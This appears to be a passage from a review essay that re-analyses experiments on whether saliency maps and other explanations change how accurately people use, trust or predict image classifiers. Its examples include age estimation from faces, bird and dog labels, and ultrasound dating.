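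### The effect on accuracy

| What participants saw | Mean error in years (95% interval) | Estimated change in error, compared with no help | Estimated change in distance from the prediction, compared with prediction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 10.0 (9.4 to 10.5) | | |
| Prediction only | 8.4 (7.8 to 9.0) | −1.8 | |
| Prediction and faithful map | 8.0 (7.5 to 8.5) | −2.2 | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) |
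| Prediction and spurious map | 8.5 (8.0 to 9.1) | −1.9 | +0.5 (−0.4 to 1.2) |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 (8.1 to 9.2) | −1.6 | +0.5 (−0.3 to 1.5) |
| Model alone | 8.5 (8.3 to 8.7) | | |

The prediction clearly helped. Adding a map changed the average error by less than half a year in either direction, and none of the differences between the maps was significant. Among the maps, the error was lowest with faithful ones and highest with random ones, but results from other groups make this weak evidence that faithful maps help. Two of these other groups had an average error of 8.0 years, the same as with the faithful map. One saw no map and instead met the model as "Pat", a fallible teammate with a robot's face. The other saw random maps without the statement about the model's accuracy.

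The estimated changes in the table come from a regression, which corrects for the luck of the draw:

y = β₀ + β(group) + β(age) × age + z(user) + z(image) + ε

Here y is the error of one guess. The two z terms adjust for each user and each photograph, so that a group does not seem less accurate merely because it contained poor guessers or was shown difficult faces. For an unaided guess, β₀ is 5.9 and each year of age adds about 0.1, so the expected error for a photograph of a 40-year-old is 9.9 years. Showing the prediction lowers that error by 1.8 years.

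Participants spent little time on the maps, taking 5.9 seconds per photograph with the faithful map and 5.2 seconds with the prediction alone. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that extensive training in reading maps might have changed the result, but note that in an earlier experiment on a different task, such training did not help when people also saw the model's predictions.

### What the null result on trust leaves open

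Chu and colleagues ran the same regression on the distance between a person's guess and the model's prediction, treating a shorter distance as more trust. The estimated distance was 3.7 years in the baseline without maps. Faithful maps shortened it by 0.4 years and random maps lengthened it by 0.5, but neither change was significant.

However, the intervals are wide enough that faithful maps could have shortened the distance by up to 1.1 years and random maps could have lengthened it by up to 1.5. Chu and colleagues describe these shifts as 30% to 40% of the 3.7, which may be somewhat too high. The 3.7 is the regression's value for a person aged zero, and the distance grows slightly with age, by an amount that the published table rounds to 0.0 per year. If the true increase were just under 0.05 per year, the distance for a 40-year-old would be almost 2 years longer, and the same shifts would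 be about 20% to 25% of it.

Changes in distance are easier to judge when converted to changes in weight. If someone's first guess is g away from the prediction and they give the prediction a weight w, their final guess is (1 − w) × g away from it. Random assignment makes these initial gaps roughly equal across groups, so a longer average distance implies a lower weight. If the weight without maps was 0.5, a distance 40% longer means the weight fell to 0.3, since 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. A distance 30% shorter means it rose to 0.65. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that random maps made people discount the predictions considerably.

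A starting weight of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* had people estimate the proportion of blue and orange pixels in a picture, then revise the estimate after seeing a machine's, and found that they used simple averaging.

The true effect of a bad map may also be too small for a trial of this size to detect. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people saw 160 photographs, each with an AI's recommendation, and stated the probability that the person shown was over 21. Participants who rated the AI's accuracy 20 percentage points higher gave its recommendation only about 0.07 more weight. If a random map lowered a user's opinion of the model by that much, and the weight she gave it fell from 0.5 to 0.43, her guess would be 14% farther from the prediction, or about half a year. Chu and colleagues observed a difference of about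 that size and could not distinguish it from chance. This calculation is only suggestive, because a correlation between people need not hold when one person changes her mind.

Chu and colleagues planned for a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference. They calculated this from the number of guesses rather than the number of people, although ten guesses by one person are not independent. The width of the intervals implies that the chance of detecting a one-year shift in distance was about 60% to 75%, and lower once they corrected for multiple comparisons.

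They also looked separately at cases in which the model was far off. When the user was accurate and the model was not, guesses in the random-map group were 1.0 year further from the prediction than in the baseline group (0.1 to 2.4 years). This difference was also not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It is hard to interpret as well, because users seem to have been classed as accurate or inaccurate by their final guesses. If so, the subset would exclude users who followed a bad prediction, even though it was meant to show whether people do that.

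The trial shows that people kept using the model when the map was random. If they had stopped, their errors would have returned to around 10 years. Instead, their estimated error was 1.6 years below that of unaided guessers (interval 0.9 to 2.5 years).

### How people used the prediction and judged the maps

After the task, participants described how they had used the prediction. Some in the random-map group noticed the problem, and one gave the prediction little weight because "it looked like the model was picking inaccurate locations". Many others focused on the predicted age instead of the map. One wrote that the model did a poor job of recognizing faces but that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

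That second attitude is quite sensible. A participant can compare the model's "34" with the face, which is a better way to judge this prediction than looking at a red patch in the corner. Participants had also read a statement of the model's accuracy. Chu and colleagues suspected that this statement had outweighed the effect of the bad maps, so they removed it for two further groups, one with spurious maps and one with random maps. The distance between participants' guesses and the model's predictions still did not grow significantly (0.3 and 0.4 years).

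Participants rated the maps on a seven-point scale. Faithful maps received 5.37, spurious maps 5.05 and random maps 4.71. Even the random maps, which were clouds of spots shown beside ten faces, thus scored above the middle of the scale. But the question covered both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable, so people may have found a spot in the corner easy to understand without finding it reasonable.

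Chu and colleagues sorted the answers of the 75 best guessers in more detail. Of these, 28.2% started from the model's prediction, 21.8% made their own guess and then adjusted it, and 17.9% considered the prediction in some less definite way. Another 9.0% used it if it seemed reasonable, 5.1% used it when they were unsure, and 10.3% ignored it. The average error of these 75 people was 5.19 years, compared with 8.5 for the model, so those who ignored the model were not necessarily discounting it. The 75 do not represent the other participants well, and with only ten photographs each, some must have been among the best because they were shown easy faces.

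It is harder to tell whether the typical participant gave the model too little weight. Unaided guesses were off by 10.0 years and the model's predictions by 8.5. If those errors were independent and unbiased, the best weight on the model would be about 0.58, and a user who chose it would be off by 6.5 years. Participants who saw the prediction were off by 8.4 years, about the same as the model alone. They may have followed the model too closely or not closely enough. Participants and the model may also have made errors on the same faces, since both presumably overestimate the age of a person who looks old for her age.

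First guesses would help to separate these explanations, but Chu and colleagues recorded them in only one group, which saw no maps. The distance between a person's answer and the model's prediction can't replace first guesses, but some later researchers have adopted it as a measure. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists a study that calls this distance "behavioral distrust", although a doctor may differ from a model simply because she has seen something it missed.

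Distance is the more defensible measure for comparing randomized groups. In the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reached the same conclusion with weight of advice as with distance.

### Maps without a prediction

In three further groups, Chu and colleagues hid the prediction. The average error was 9.7 years for participants who saw only the faithful map, 10.2 for those who saw maps from a less accurate network, and 10.0 for those with no help. Neither map group differed significantly from the unaided group. This is not surprising, since a map that marks the eyes of every face directs people's attention to where they would have looked anyway.

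The third group received less detailed help and did better. Chu and colleagues went through 200 maps by hand, counted which parts of the face were red, and used the counts to write a general guide. Its instructions were to look first at the area around the eyes and at lines anywhere on the face, then at the mouth and nose. Participants saw a reminder with every photograph. In the regression, the guide reduced the error by 1.2 years (0.4 to 2.0), two thirds as much as the prediction did. The difference in raw average error was smaller, at 9.4 years with the guide and 10.0 without.

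The guide may have worked because it stated what people would otherwise have had to work out from many separate maps. It may also have worked by reminding people to look carefully. No group received a reminder without the information about facial regions, so the trial cannot distinguish these two explanations.

### When people have nothing but the map

Map quality can matter a lot when people have no other evidence. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also held the model's answers fixed and varied the map, but in finer steps. Their 200 participants saw line charts of artificial data. A simulated AI sorted each chart into class A or class B based on one stretch of the line, and a heatmap overlapped with that stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice charts with the AI's answer revealed, participants predicted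 its answer for 20 more.

Participants predicted the AI's answers less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but their accuracy did not fall further between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Worse maps reduced the number of people who worked out the AI's rule well enough to predict its answers, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate. Even with perfect maps, only some participants did much better than chance.

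People have no experience to help them interpret a chart of artificial data, so the heatmap was their only clue to what the AI was doing. In the age trial, people had a lifetime of experience with faces and could see the model's answer, so they could ignore a bad map with almost no harm to their guesses.

Baer and colleagues also review three earlier experiments in which incorrect explanations did lower the accuracy of people's own decisions. In one, by Morrison and colleagues, people classified birds, and accuracy fell most among non-experts. At least two of the three used written explanations. A reader may believe a false written claim about what is in the picture, whereas a misplaced red patch only directs attention to an unhelpful part of it.

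### Later trials that measured the weight

The closest later counterpart to the age trial that measured weight of advice is *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025). Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated how many weeks old a fetus was from an ultrasound image of its head. They judged 65 images unaided, again at least a day later with the model's estimate, and a third time with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation combined heatmaps with similar image regions from the training data, to show that "this looks like that".

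The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the prediction and to 14.3 with the explanation. The weight of advice was 0.65 with the prediction alone and 0.71 with the explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). Based on the published standard deviations, the 95% interval for the change is about −0.16 to +0.28, so the explanation could have led clinicians to discount the prediction moderately or to rely on it substantially more.

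The clinicians seem to have discounted the model at both stages. Its average error was 9.4 days, so the best weight on its prediction would be about 0.86 if its errors and the clinicians' were independent, and higher if they tended to err on the same images. Nicolson and colleagues also counted how often clinicians failed to move towards the model when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and how often they moved towards it when it was further away. When clinicians saw explanations, the first mistake was about twice as common as the second.

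The average hid large differences between people. One clinician's estimates fell within the model's two-week range 49% of the time without the explanation and 98% with it. Another's rate dropped from 97% to 69%, and that clinician reported that the explanations had made them lose interest in the algorithm's predictions. Chu and colleagues reported mostly averages, which could hide opposite reactions like these.

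The study had only ten participants, so none of these findings is firm. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so by the third they had already seen each prediction once, and no group repeated the task without explanations. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of heatmaps, because participants saw them together with the comparison images.

The studies that have both random assignment and a reasonable number of participants use yes-or-no tasks, where researchers can measure whether people change their answers but not how much weight they give the model's prediction. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without the model, which was right on ten of them. Some saw only its prediction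 and confidence score, while others also saw a Grad-CAM map, similar images or a written explanation.

When the model was right, seeing its prediction raised people's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points without the map and 9.5 with it. When the model was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points without the map and 15.3 with it. Both differences suggest slightly more reliance on the model with a map, but each is under one point. Written explanations had a much larger effect, raising accuracy by 13.4 points when the model was right and lowering it by 21.1 when it was wrong. The experiment could therefore detect when an explanation changes how far people follow a model, and it detected no such change from the map. It may still have missed an effect of a few points, since each person saw only two wrong predictions.

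Doctors can also discount a model's predictions heavily when there is no map. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified skin lesions before and after seeing an AI's advice. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the dermatologist switched to the correct answer in 139 (10%). In another 569 cases the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist switched to a wrong answer in 82. The net gain was 57 correct answers out of more than 5,000, or about one percentage point.

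## Accepting or rejecting a model's label

When a model predicts an age, people can move their own guess part of the way towards it, but they can only accept or reject a label such as "lorikeet". Researchers can therefore count how many wrong labels people accept.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, recruited 320 people online to judge whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Participants saw each photograph with the network's label and confidence score. Half judged photographs from ImageNet, which has 1000 mostly everyday categories, and the other half judged photographs of dogs labelled by breed. Because few people know every category, participants read a short definition of the label and saw three typical photographs of that category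 before each question. After practice with feedback, each person judged 30 photographs.

One group, the baseline, saw only the confidence score. Another also saw a Grad-CAM map, and a third saw a map from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the small set of pixels that gives the predicted class its highest score. A fourth group saw maps from a program that marks the most eye-catching object in a photograph without using the classifier. If these maps helped as much as Grad-CAM, the help could not have come from insight into the classifier. The last group saw the three nearest examples, which are the training photographs of the predicted class that the network represents most similarly to the new one.

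The network's label was right for a third of the photographs and wrong for another third. The rest were adversarial images, in which the researchers had changed the pixels very slightly so that the network gave a wrong label.

| Shown with the label | Team accuracy, ImageNet | Team accuracy, dogs | Wrong labels accepted, ImageNet | Wrong labels accepted, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44% | 61.71% | 39% | 58% |
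| Score and Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% | 41% | 61% |
| Score and extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% | 40% | 68% |
| Score and classifier-blind map | 72.06% | 61.67% | 40% | 54% |
| Score and nearest examples | 76.08% | 57.20% | 37% | 67% |

The last two columns leave out the adversarial images. Grad-CAM hardly changed people's accuracy on ImageNet, and its small disadvantage on dogs was not significant. People were most accurate on ImageNet with nearest examples, significantly more so than with Grad-CAM or the classifier-blind map, although Nguyen and colleagues report no significant lead over the confidence score alone. On dogs, nearest examples and extremal perturbation both made people significantly less accurate than the score alone.

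Two thirds of all labels were wrong, so a participant who rejected every label without looking would have been right about 67% of the time. No group judging dogs did that well. But participants did not know how many labels were wrong, and outside an experiment most labels are right.

The researchers therefore also estimated accuracy for the ordinary mix of photographs. On ImageNet, a rule that accepts every label with a confidence score of at least 0.55 would be right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the score reached 84.8%, and people who saw heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. This is the study's best evidence in favour of maps, but it depends heavily on easy photographs, which make up three quarters of the ordinary mix. When the label of an easy photograph was right, people accepted it 98.0% of the time with Grad-CAM and 92.2% without a map, based on roughly 100 judgements each. When the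 label was wrong, they rejected it slightly less often with Grad-CAM (77.6%) than without a map (78.6%). People with the classifier-blind map also accepted more of the right labels (95.7%), although that map had nothing to do with the network. The maps may simply have made people more willing to accept labels, which improves accuracy when most labels are right.

On adversarial dog photographs, that readiness made people less accurate. The published averages imply that people were right on about 68% of these images with the score alone, 65% with Grad-CAM and 58% with nearest examples. Grad-CAM often highlighted a large part of the dog's body without marking anything that distinguishes one breed from another. The nearest examples often showed a breed that looks almost identical to the true one, such as a mountain dog for a Gordon setter.

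Nearest examples therefore help only if the user can see how they differ from the photograph. A bee-eater that the network labelled "lorikeet" looks wrong next to three real lorikeets because it lacks their blue and orange plumage. Without a visible difference, examples can make people more likely to accept a wrong label. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), people accepted 63% and 69% of wrong predictions with two kinds of example-based explanation, compared with 47% without any explanation.

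Knowing how a map works did not obviously help either. Five machine-learning researchers who judged ImageNet labels with Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, no better than lay people. Six other researchers, who were given nearest examples, were right 76.7% of the time. Both groups are too small to draw firm conclusions about experts.

### Believing a prediction and telling right from wrong

People may accept a wrong label because they tend to say yes, or because they can't see that another label is better. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used a separate task for each possibility. In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph with the explanation for one prediction and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four candidate classes and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the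 time. The researchers hid the class names, so participants had to rely on the explanations. Each version of each task had 50 participants.

| Results with Grad-CAM | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Correct class picked from four, model right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Correct class picked from four, model wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |

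In the bird experiment, people accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations lead people to believe a model even when it is wrong. But they had no baseline without maps, because a photograph with no map or class name would have given participants nothing to judge, so the 67.2% acceptance rate can't show that the maps caused the acceptance. In the dog experiment, people accepted 58% of wrong labels with no map at all, which suggests that much of the acceptance has other causes.

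The distinction task is more informative because a general tendency to say yes does not help people choose among four classes. People often identified the correct bird when the model was right. When the model was wrong, they did about as well as by guessing, although they could still identify the class it had predicted 54% of the time. Grad-CAM maps thus gave them some information about which class the model had predicted but almost none about whether the prediction was wrong.

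*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague impressions on a fine-grained scale, which can produce unreliable answers. The objection is reasonable for the confidence ratings in the agreement task, but it matters less when people pick one of four classes.

Participants nevertheless valued explanations. For low-risk uses, they said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate. For high-risk uses, the difference had to be 10.9 points.

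### From the right place to the right label

Müller writes that people commonly make the error of inferring that a prediction is correct because its map highlights an informative part of the image. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes a theory that may explain this: people imagine the map they would expect for each possible label and compare the real map with it. To estimate the expected maps, the researchers asked some participants to outline the regions that mattered for a given label. Other participants then had to infer which of two labels the model had chosen, with or without a saliency map.

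Comparing the actual map with the expected one works well when the two labels refer to different objects. In a photograph of a dog beside a guitar, people expect the map for "guitar" to cover the guitar, so a map on the dog counts against that label. But if the choice is between two dog breeds, people expect the map to cover the dog for either label, so a user who only checks whether it does will find that it fits the wrong breed as well as the right one.

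Bayes' rule shows how little such a check is worth:

odds that the label is right, given the map = odds before seeing the map × P(map on the object | label right) / P(map on the object | label wrong)

As an invented example, suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its saliency map covers the object in 95% of right predictions and 85% of wrong ones. The odds that a label is right start at 4 to 1. A map that covers the object multiplies them by 0.95/0.85, or 1.12, which raises the probability from 80% to only 82%. A map that misses the object multiplies them by 0.05/0.15, which lowers the probability to 57%, so the label is still more likely to be right than wrong. In this example, a map that misses the object is much stronger evidence than one that covers it, but it is also rare.

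Real maps often have this problem. In the ImageNet experiment, Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heatmaps often marked the main object whether or not the label was right. Kim and colleagues also tested BagNet, a network that makes one heatmap per class, adds up the values in each and predicts the class with the highest total. Participants could therefore identify its prediction by finding the reddest of four maps. They identified the prediction 50.4% of the time on bird photographs that the network had classified correctly, apparently because the maps for the leading classes looked so similar.

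If people simply trusted maps that highlighted the right object, they should accept a label more often when its map fits the object better. The evidence for this is mixed. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's confidence in a prediction and how well the heatmap was placed. In the ImageNet and dog experiments, the correlation between the map's overlap with the object and people's accuracy was at most 0.22. That analysis included only correctly labelled photographs, so being accurate meant accepting the label. Perhaps people were satisfied with any map that roughly covered the object.

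Experiments that deliberately made some explanations poor found a clearer effect. Müller reports that in one of Maehigashi's 2023 experiments, well-placed and interpretable maps led people to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), an experiment on recognizing activities in videos, kept the AI equally accurate in every group. People agreed most with answers that had sensible explanations and least with answers that had poor ones, and they rejected some correct answers.

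*Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) also examined trust. Participants judged whether a body shape was obese or whether a person looked drowsy. Some saw the AI's answer and could accept or reject it, while others decided beforehand whether to let the AI answer. The researchers made good Grad-CAM maps by removing the backgrounds before training the model, and poor ones by leaving the backgrounds in. More interpretable maps raised trust in the harder task, judging drowsiness.

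Maehigashi and colleagues also report that merely displaying a map lowered trust in this task, but their result does not establish that any map in the experiment did so. Their statistical model had one term for the presence of a map and another for its interpretability, which people had rated from 1 to 5. The researchers entered 0 for participants who saw no map. The term for presence therefore describes a map with an interpretability of 0, which is below the lowest possible rating.

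Chu and colleagues' random maps had no significant effect of this kind, but their participants could check a predicted age against the face. A lay person who reads "Gordon setter" may have little to check the label against. There is also some evidence that people respond to more than the position of a map. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), clinicians were most certain of a finding when the AI's advice and its explanation were both correct.

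### Maps and the model's own uncertainty

*Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions Under Different Levels of Uncertainty* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that maps made people less sceptical of predictions about which the model itself was unsure. A map would be useful if it made them more sceptical. Each of 659 people classified one handwritten digit with a model's help and saw a Grad-CAM map, nearest examples, a written explanation or no explanation. The researchers measured the model's uncertainty by running it many times with some of its neurons randomly switched off and checking how much its answers varied. Participants did not see this measure.

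Compared with no explanation, a saliency map multiplied the odds that people agreed with the model by about 5.3 when the model was uncertain and by about 0.3 when it was confident. If half of the people would have agreed without a map, then with one, 84% would agree with uncertain predictions and 23% with confident ones.

These effects are large, but Cau and colleagues assigned different digits to each style of explanation, so the results for maps depend on only four digits with confident predictions and four with uncertain ones. One or two odd-looking digits could have shifted the results considerably. However, the same pattern appeared in a parallel experiment with 665 people and online reviews, where highlighting influential words multiplied the odds of agreement by about 5.1 for uncertain predictions and 0.4 for confident ones.

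Müller interprets the result as people contradicting the model in the wrong situations. That would be true in ordinary use, where confident predictions are usually right more often. But this experiment used one right and one wrong prediction for every combination of conditions, so confident predictions were no more likely to be right than uncertain ones. Agreeing more often therefore helped on right predictions about as much as it hurt on wrong ones, which may be why maps had no significant effect on accuracy. Nearest examples raised agreement at both levels of uncertainty, and they made people significantly less accurate when the model was confident but wrong.

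Participants also seem to have had trouble recognizing when the model was uncertain. Among those who saw some explanation of an uncertain prediction for a digit, only 22% thought the model was "not very confident".

An explanation may also change people's confidence in their own answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with an explanation added. Their average confidence barely changed after the prediction (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation, although their answers became no more accurate. The study had only about 27 participants, judging from its published statistics, and they may have become more confident simply because they were answering for the third time. A larger experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026),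 used explanations from a language model instead of maps and found no such rise. Average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale with or without explanations, and self-reported reliance did not differ significantly either.

### Telling the model where to look

Users who see that a map is in the wrong place might benefit from being able to move it. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always ...*, tested this with a bird classifier that divides a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. The classifier finds 50 similar training photographs, compares their patches with those of the new one and chooses a label from the best matches. With the fixed explanation, users saw five training photographs of the predicted species and the patches that matched. With steering, they could also choose which patches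 the classifier used and see its new label and explanation. In both conditions, they had to accept or reject the original label.

Eighteen people with a background in machine learning made 1400 decisions. They were right 72.68% of the time with the fixed explanation and 73.57% with steering, which was not a significant difference. Based on the published standard deviations, the experiment could have missed a true difference of several points. Steering did not help people catch errors, since they rejected 60.1% of wrong labels without it and 59.4% with it. The researchers suspect that the classifier's attention was usually on the right place already, because most of the birds were clearly visible and near the centre of the photograph. A user who moves the model's attention from one part of a bird to another may still get the wrong species.

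Participants paid attention to whether steering changed the label. They accepted 90.8% of correct labels that stayed the same, but 75.2% of those that changed. They rejected 52.6% of wrong labels that stayed the same, 62.1% of those that changed to another wrong label and 65.4% of those that changed to the correct one.

As a rough estimate, these percentages imply that 74% of right labels stayed the same, compared with 28% to 47% of wrong ones. Labels that changed were therefore more likely to be wrong than labels that didn't, yet participants still accepted more than a third of the wrong labels that changed. But a user who accepted every label that stayed the same and rejected every label that changed would have been right only about 64% to 73% of the time, at best about as often as participants who could not steer the model.

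## Predicting what the model will answer

In some experiments, researchers hide the model's answer and ask people to predict it, rather than showing them the answer and asking them to accept or reject it. A participant might see a photograph of a barn and have to say whether the model labelled it "barn" or "flagpole". If the model labelled it "flagpole", that is the correct response, even though the photograph shows a barn. Researchers call this task forward simulation and use it to measure understanding, since someone who knows how a model works should be able to anticipate its mistakes.

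### Expecting the model to agree

The barn example comes from an experiment by Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*. They told 631 people that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. For each of 150 photographs, participants chose which of two labels the robot would give, and they never found out whether they had chosen correctly. The model had labelled 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly. For those 100, the options were the true label and the model's incorrect label.

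Some participants saw only the photograph and the two labels. Others also saw saliency maps, example photographs from both categories, or both. To make a map, Yang and colleagues hid parts of the photograph with 1000 random masks, one at a time, and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that kept the model's confidence in its label high.

Participants who saw no explanation predicted 85.3% of the model's right answers but only 32.5% of its wrong ones, and were right about half the time overall. This resembles the result of always picking the true label, which would predict all of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues call this pattern belief projection, meaning that people assume the model will classify an image as they would. It was stronger for familiar categories, where people can easily tell what the photograph shows.

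Projection is hard to distinguish from a general faith in machines. A participant who thinks the model is nearly always right will also pick the label she believes is true, and she will know the true label more often when the category is familiar. Separate studies support each tendency. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people overestimated how similar an AI's choices were to human choices. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people overestimated how well AI performed relative to themselves. Either way, people without an explanation expect too few mistakes when the model makes many.

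### What the maps changed

Participants who saw maps together with helpful examples correctly predicted 44.0% of the model's wrong answers, 11 percentage points more than people without explanations. They also predicted fewer of its right answers (78.9%). This comparison does not separate the effect of the maps from that of the examples, but Yang and colleagues also ran regressions across all 15 conditions. There, maps multiplied the odds of predicting a wrong answer by about 1.54 and the odds of predicting a right answer by about 0.57. People who would otherwise predict 33% of the wrong answers and 85% of the right ones would therefore predict roughly 43% and 77% with maps.

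Maps lowered the odds that people would pick the true label as the model's answer by about 35% when the model was wrong and 43% when it was right. People seem to have expected more mistakes everywhere, without getting much better at telling where they would occur. Maps may have helped them recognize particular mistakes, such as the barn, where the map gave less weight to the building than to the weathervane, a thin pole that might suggest a flagpole. But if this had happened often, people with maps should have stopped picking the true label mainly where the model was wrong.

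Confusion alone would not produce these numbers. If maps had led people to toss a coin on a quarter of the photographs, they would have predicted about 76% of the right answers, close to the estimate of 77%, but only 37% of the wrong ones instead of 43%. Maps also weakened the effect of familiarity, so people became more willing to expect a mistake even on photographs they found easy.

### When expecting mistakes pays

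Expecting more mistakes from an accurate model is a way of discounting its predictions. Participants without explanations predicted that the model would give the true label about 73% of the time, and the estimates above imply about 64% for those with maps. The model was right on only 33% of these photographs, so people with maps still overestimated its accuracy. But if a model were right 90% of the time, the same drop would make people's expectations less accurate.

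The effect on their predictions depends on the model's error rate e. With the rounded estimates, maps add 10 points when the model is wrong and cost 8 when it is right:

change in correct predictions = 10 × e − 8 × (1 − e)

This is positive only if e is above 8/18, or about 44%.

| Illustrative calculation: model's error rate | Correct predictions without maps | Correct predictions with maps | Change in points |
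|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (as in the experiment) | 50.3% | 54.3% | +4.0 |
| 50% | 59.0% | 60.0% | +1.0 |
| 20% | 74.6% | 70.2% | −4.4 |
| 10% | 79.8% | 73.6% | −6.2 |

The calculation assumes that people would react to maps in the same way whatever the error rate. This is plausible because participants received no feedback, so they could not learn how often the model failed. If a model errs on one image in ten, a person who can recognize the objects would predict its answers best by assuming that it agrees with her. The improvement that Yang and colleagues found therefore depends on their choice to include twice as many wrong model answers as right ones.

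### Learning from maps of other images

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones for which the network's result was known. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps of those 12 examples, but nobody saw a map of the photograph they had to judge. Those who saw maps therefore had to work out what the network responded to in the examples and then look for it in the new photograph.

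People with saliency maps correctly predicted 60.7% of the model's results, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one photograph per person. The published totals and group sizes are enough to calculate where the gain occurred.

| Photographs | Correct predictions without maps | Correct predictions with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Animal present and detected (6) | 79.2% | 79.7% |
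| Animal present but missed (4) | 29.7% | 43.8% |
| Animal absent but "detected" (4) | 44.5% | 49.2% |
| All 14 | 55.1% | 60.7% |

In this study, maps helped people predict the network's errors without making them worse at predicting its correct results. Most of the gain came from four photographs in which the network missed the animal, so the gain may not carry over to other pictures. Perhaps participants learned from the maps which parts of a horse the network needed and noticed when those parts were hard to see. When participants listed what the network was sensitive to, 84% of the features they named with maps were ones that a map can mark, such as legs or an outline, compared with 55% without maps.

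Participants overestimated the network even with maps. Across both groups, they expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. They would have done better by always answering that the network would detect the animal, which was true of 10 of the 14 photographs (71%). They did not know this, but it shows how little they had learned about the network from the maps.

Studying examples with maps helps people predict a model's answers much more when the model relies on something easy to locate. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) trained people on examples with maps and then tested them on new images without any. One network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the last of three tests, people who had trained with Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9%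 for those who had trained without maps. Maps made without using the network did not help, so the gain did not come just from having more to look at.

None of the six map methods helped significantly with a network that confused kit foxes and red foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect the reason is the same as with dog breeds, that a map shows which region mattered but not what the network detected there. Their finding that maps generally helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike supports this explanation, but they compared only three pairs of classes.

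People can correctly predict a model's answers without understanding the model. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with line charts, some participants predicted the AI's answers well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used.

Even without seeing maps, people can become less likely to expect a model to perform as they would. *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed 68 people which vehicles a detector had found, missed or falsely reported in driving scenes. Half also saw maps. After this training, both groups expected the detector to perform less like them than they had before, and the maps made no significant difference. But their expectations came no closer to the detector's actual performance. Yang and colleagues' participants never saw the model's answers, so a strange map may have been their only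 evidence that the model differed from them. Maps may add little once people have seen a model's actual mistakes.

### Guessing which mistake the model made

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed online workers a photograph with its correct label and told them that an algorithm had misidentified it. They asked the workers to pick the algorithm's label from five options, four of which were random labels. Scepticism could not help with this task because the workers already knew that the model was wrong. Some workers also saw five saliency maps of the photograph, made with three methods.

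The maps made people worse at predicting the model's answers. In the first experiment, accuracy was 73% with maps and 81% without. In the second, it was 63% with maps and 73% without. Each design has a weakness. The first experiment used different photographs in the two conditions, and most workers took part in both. The second used the same photographs but different workers, some of whom judged many images, so a few careless people could have affected the result. Still, the similar drop under two different designs is reassuring.

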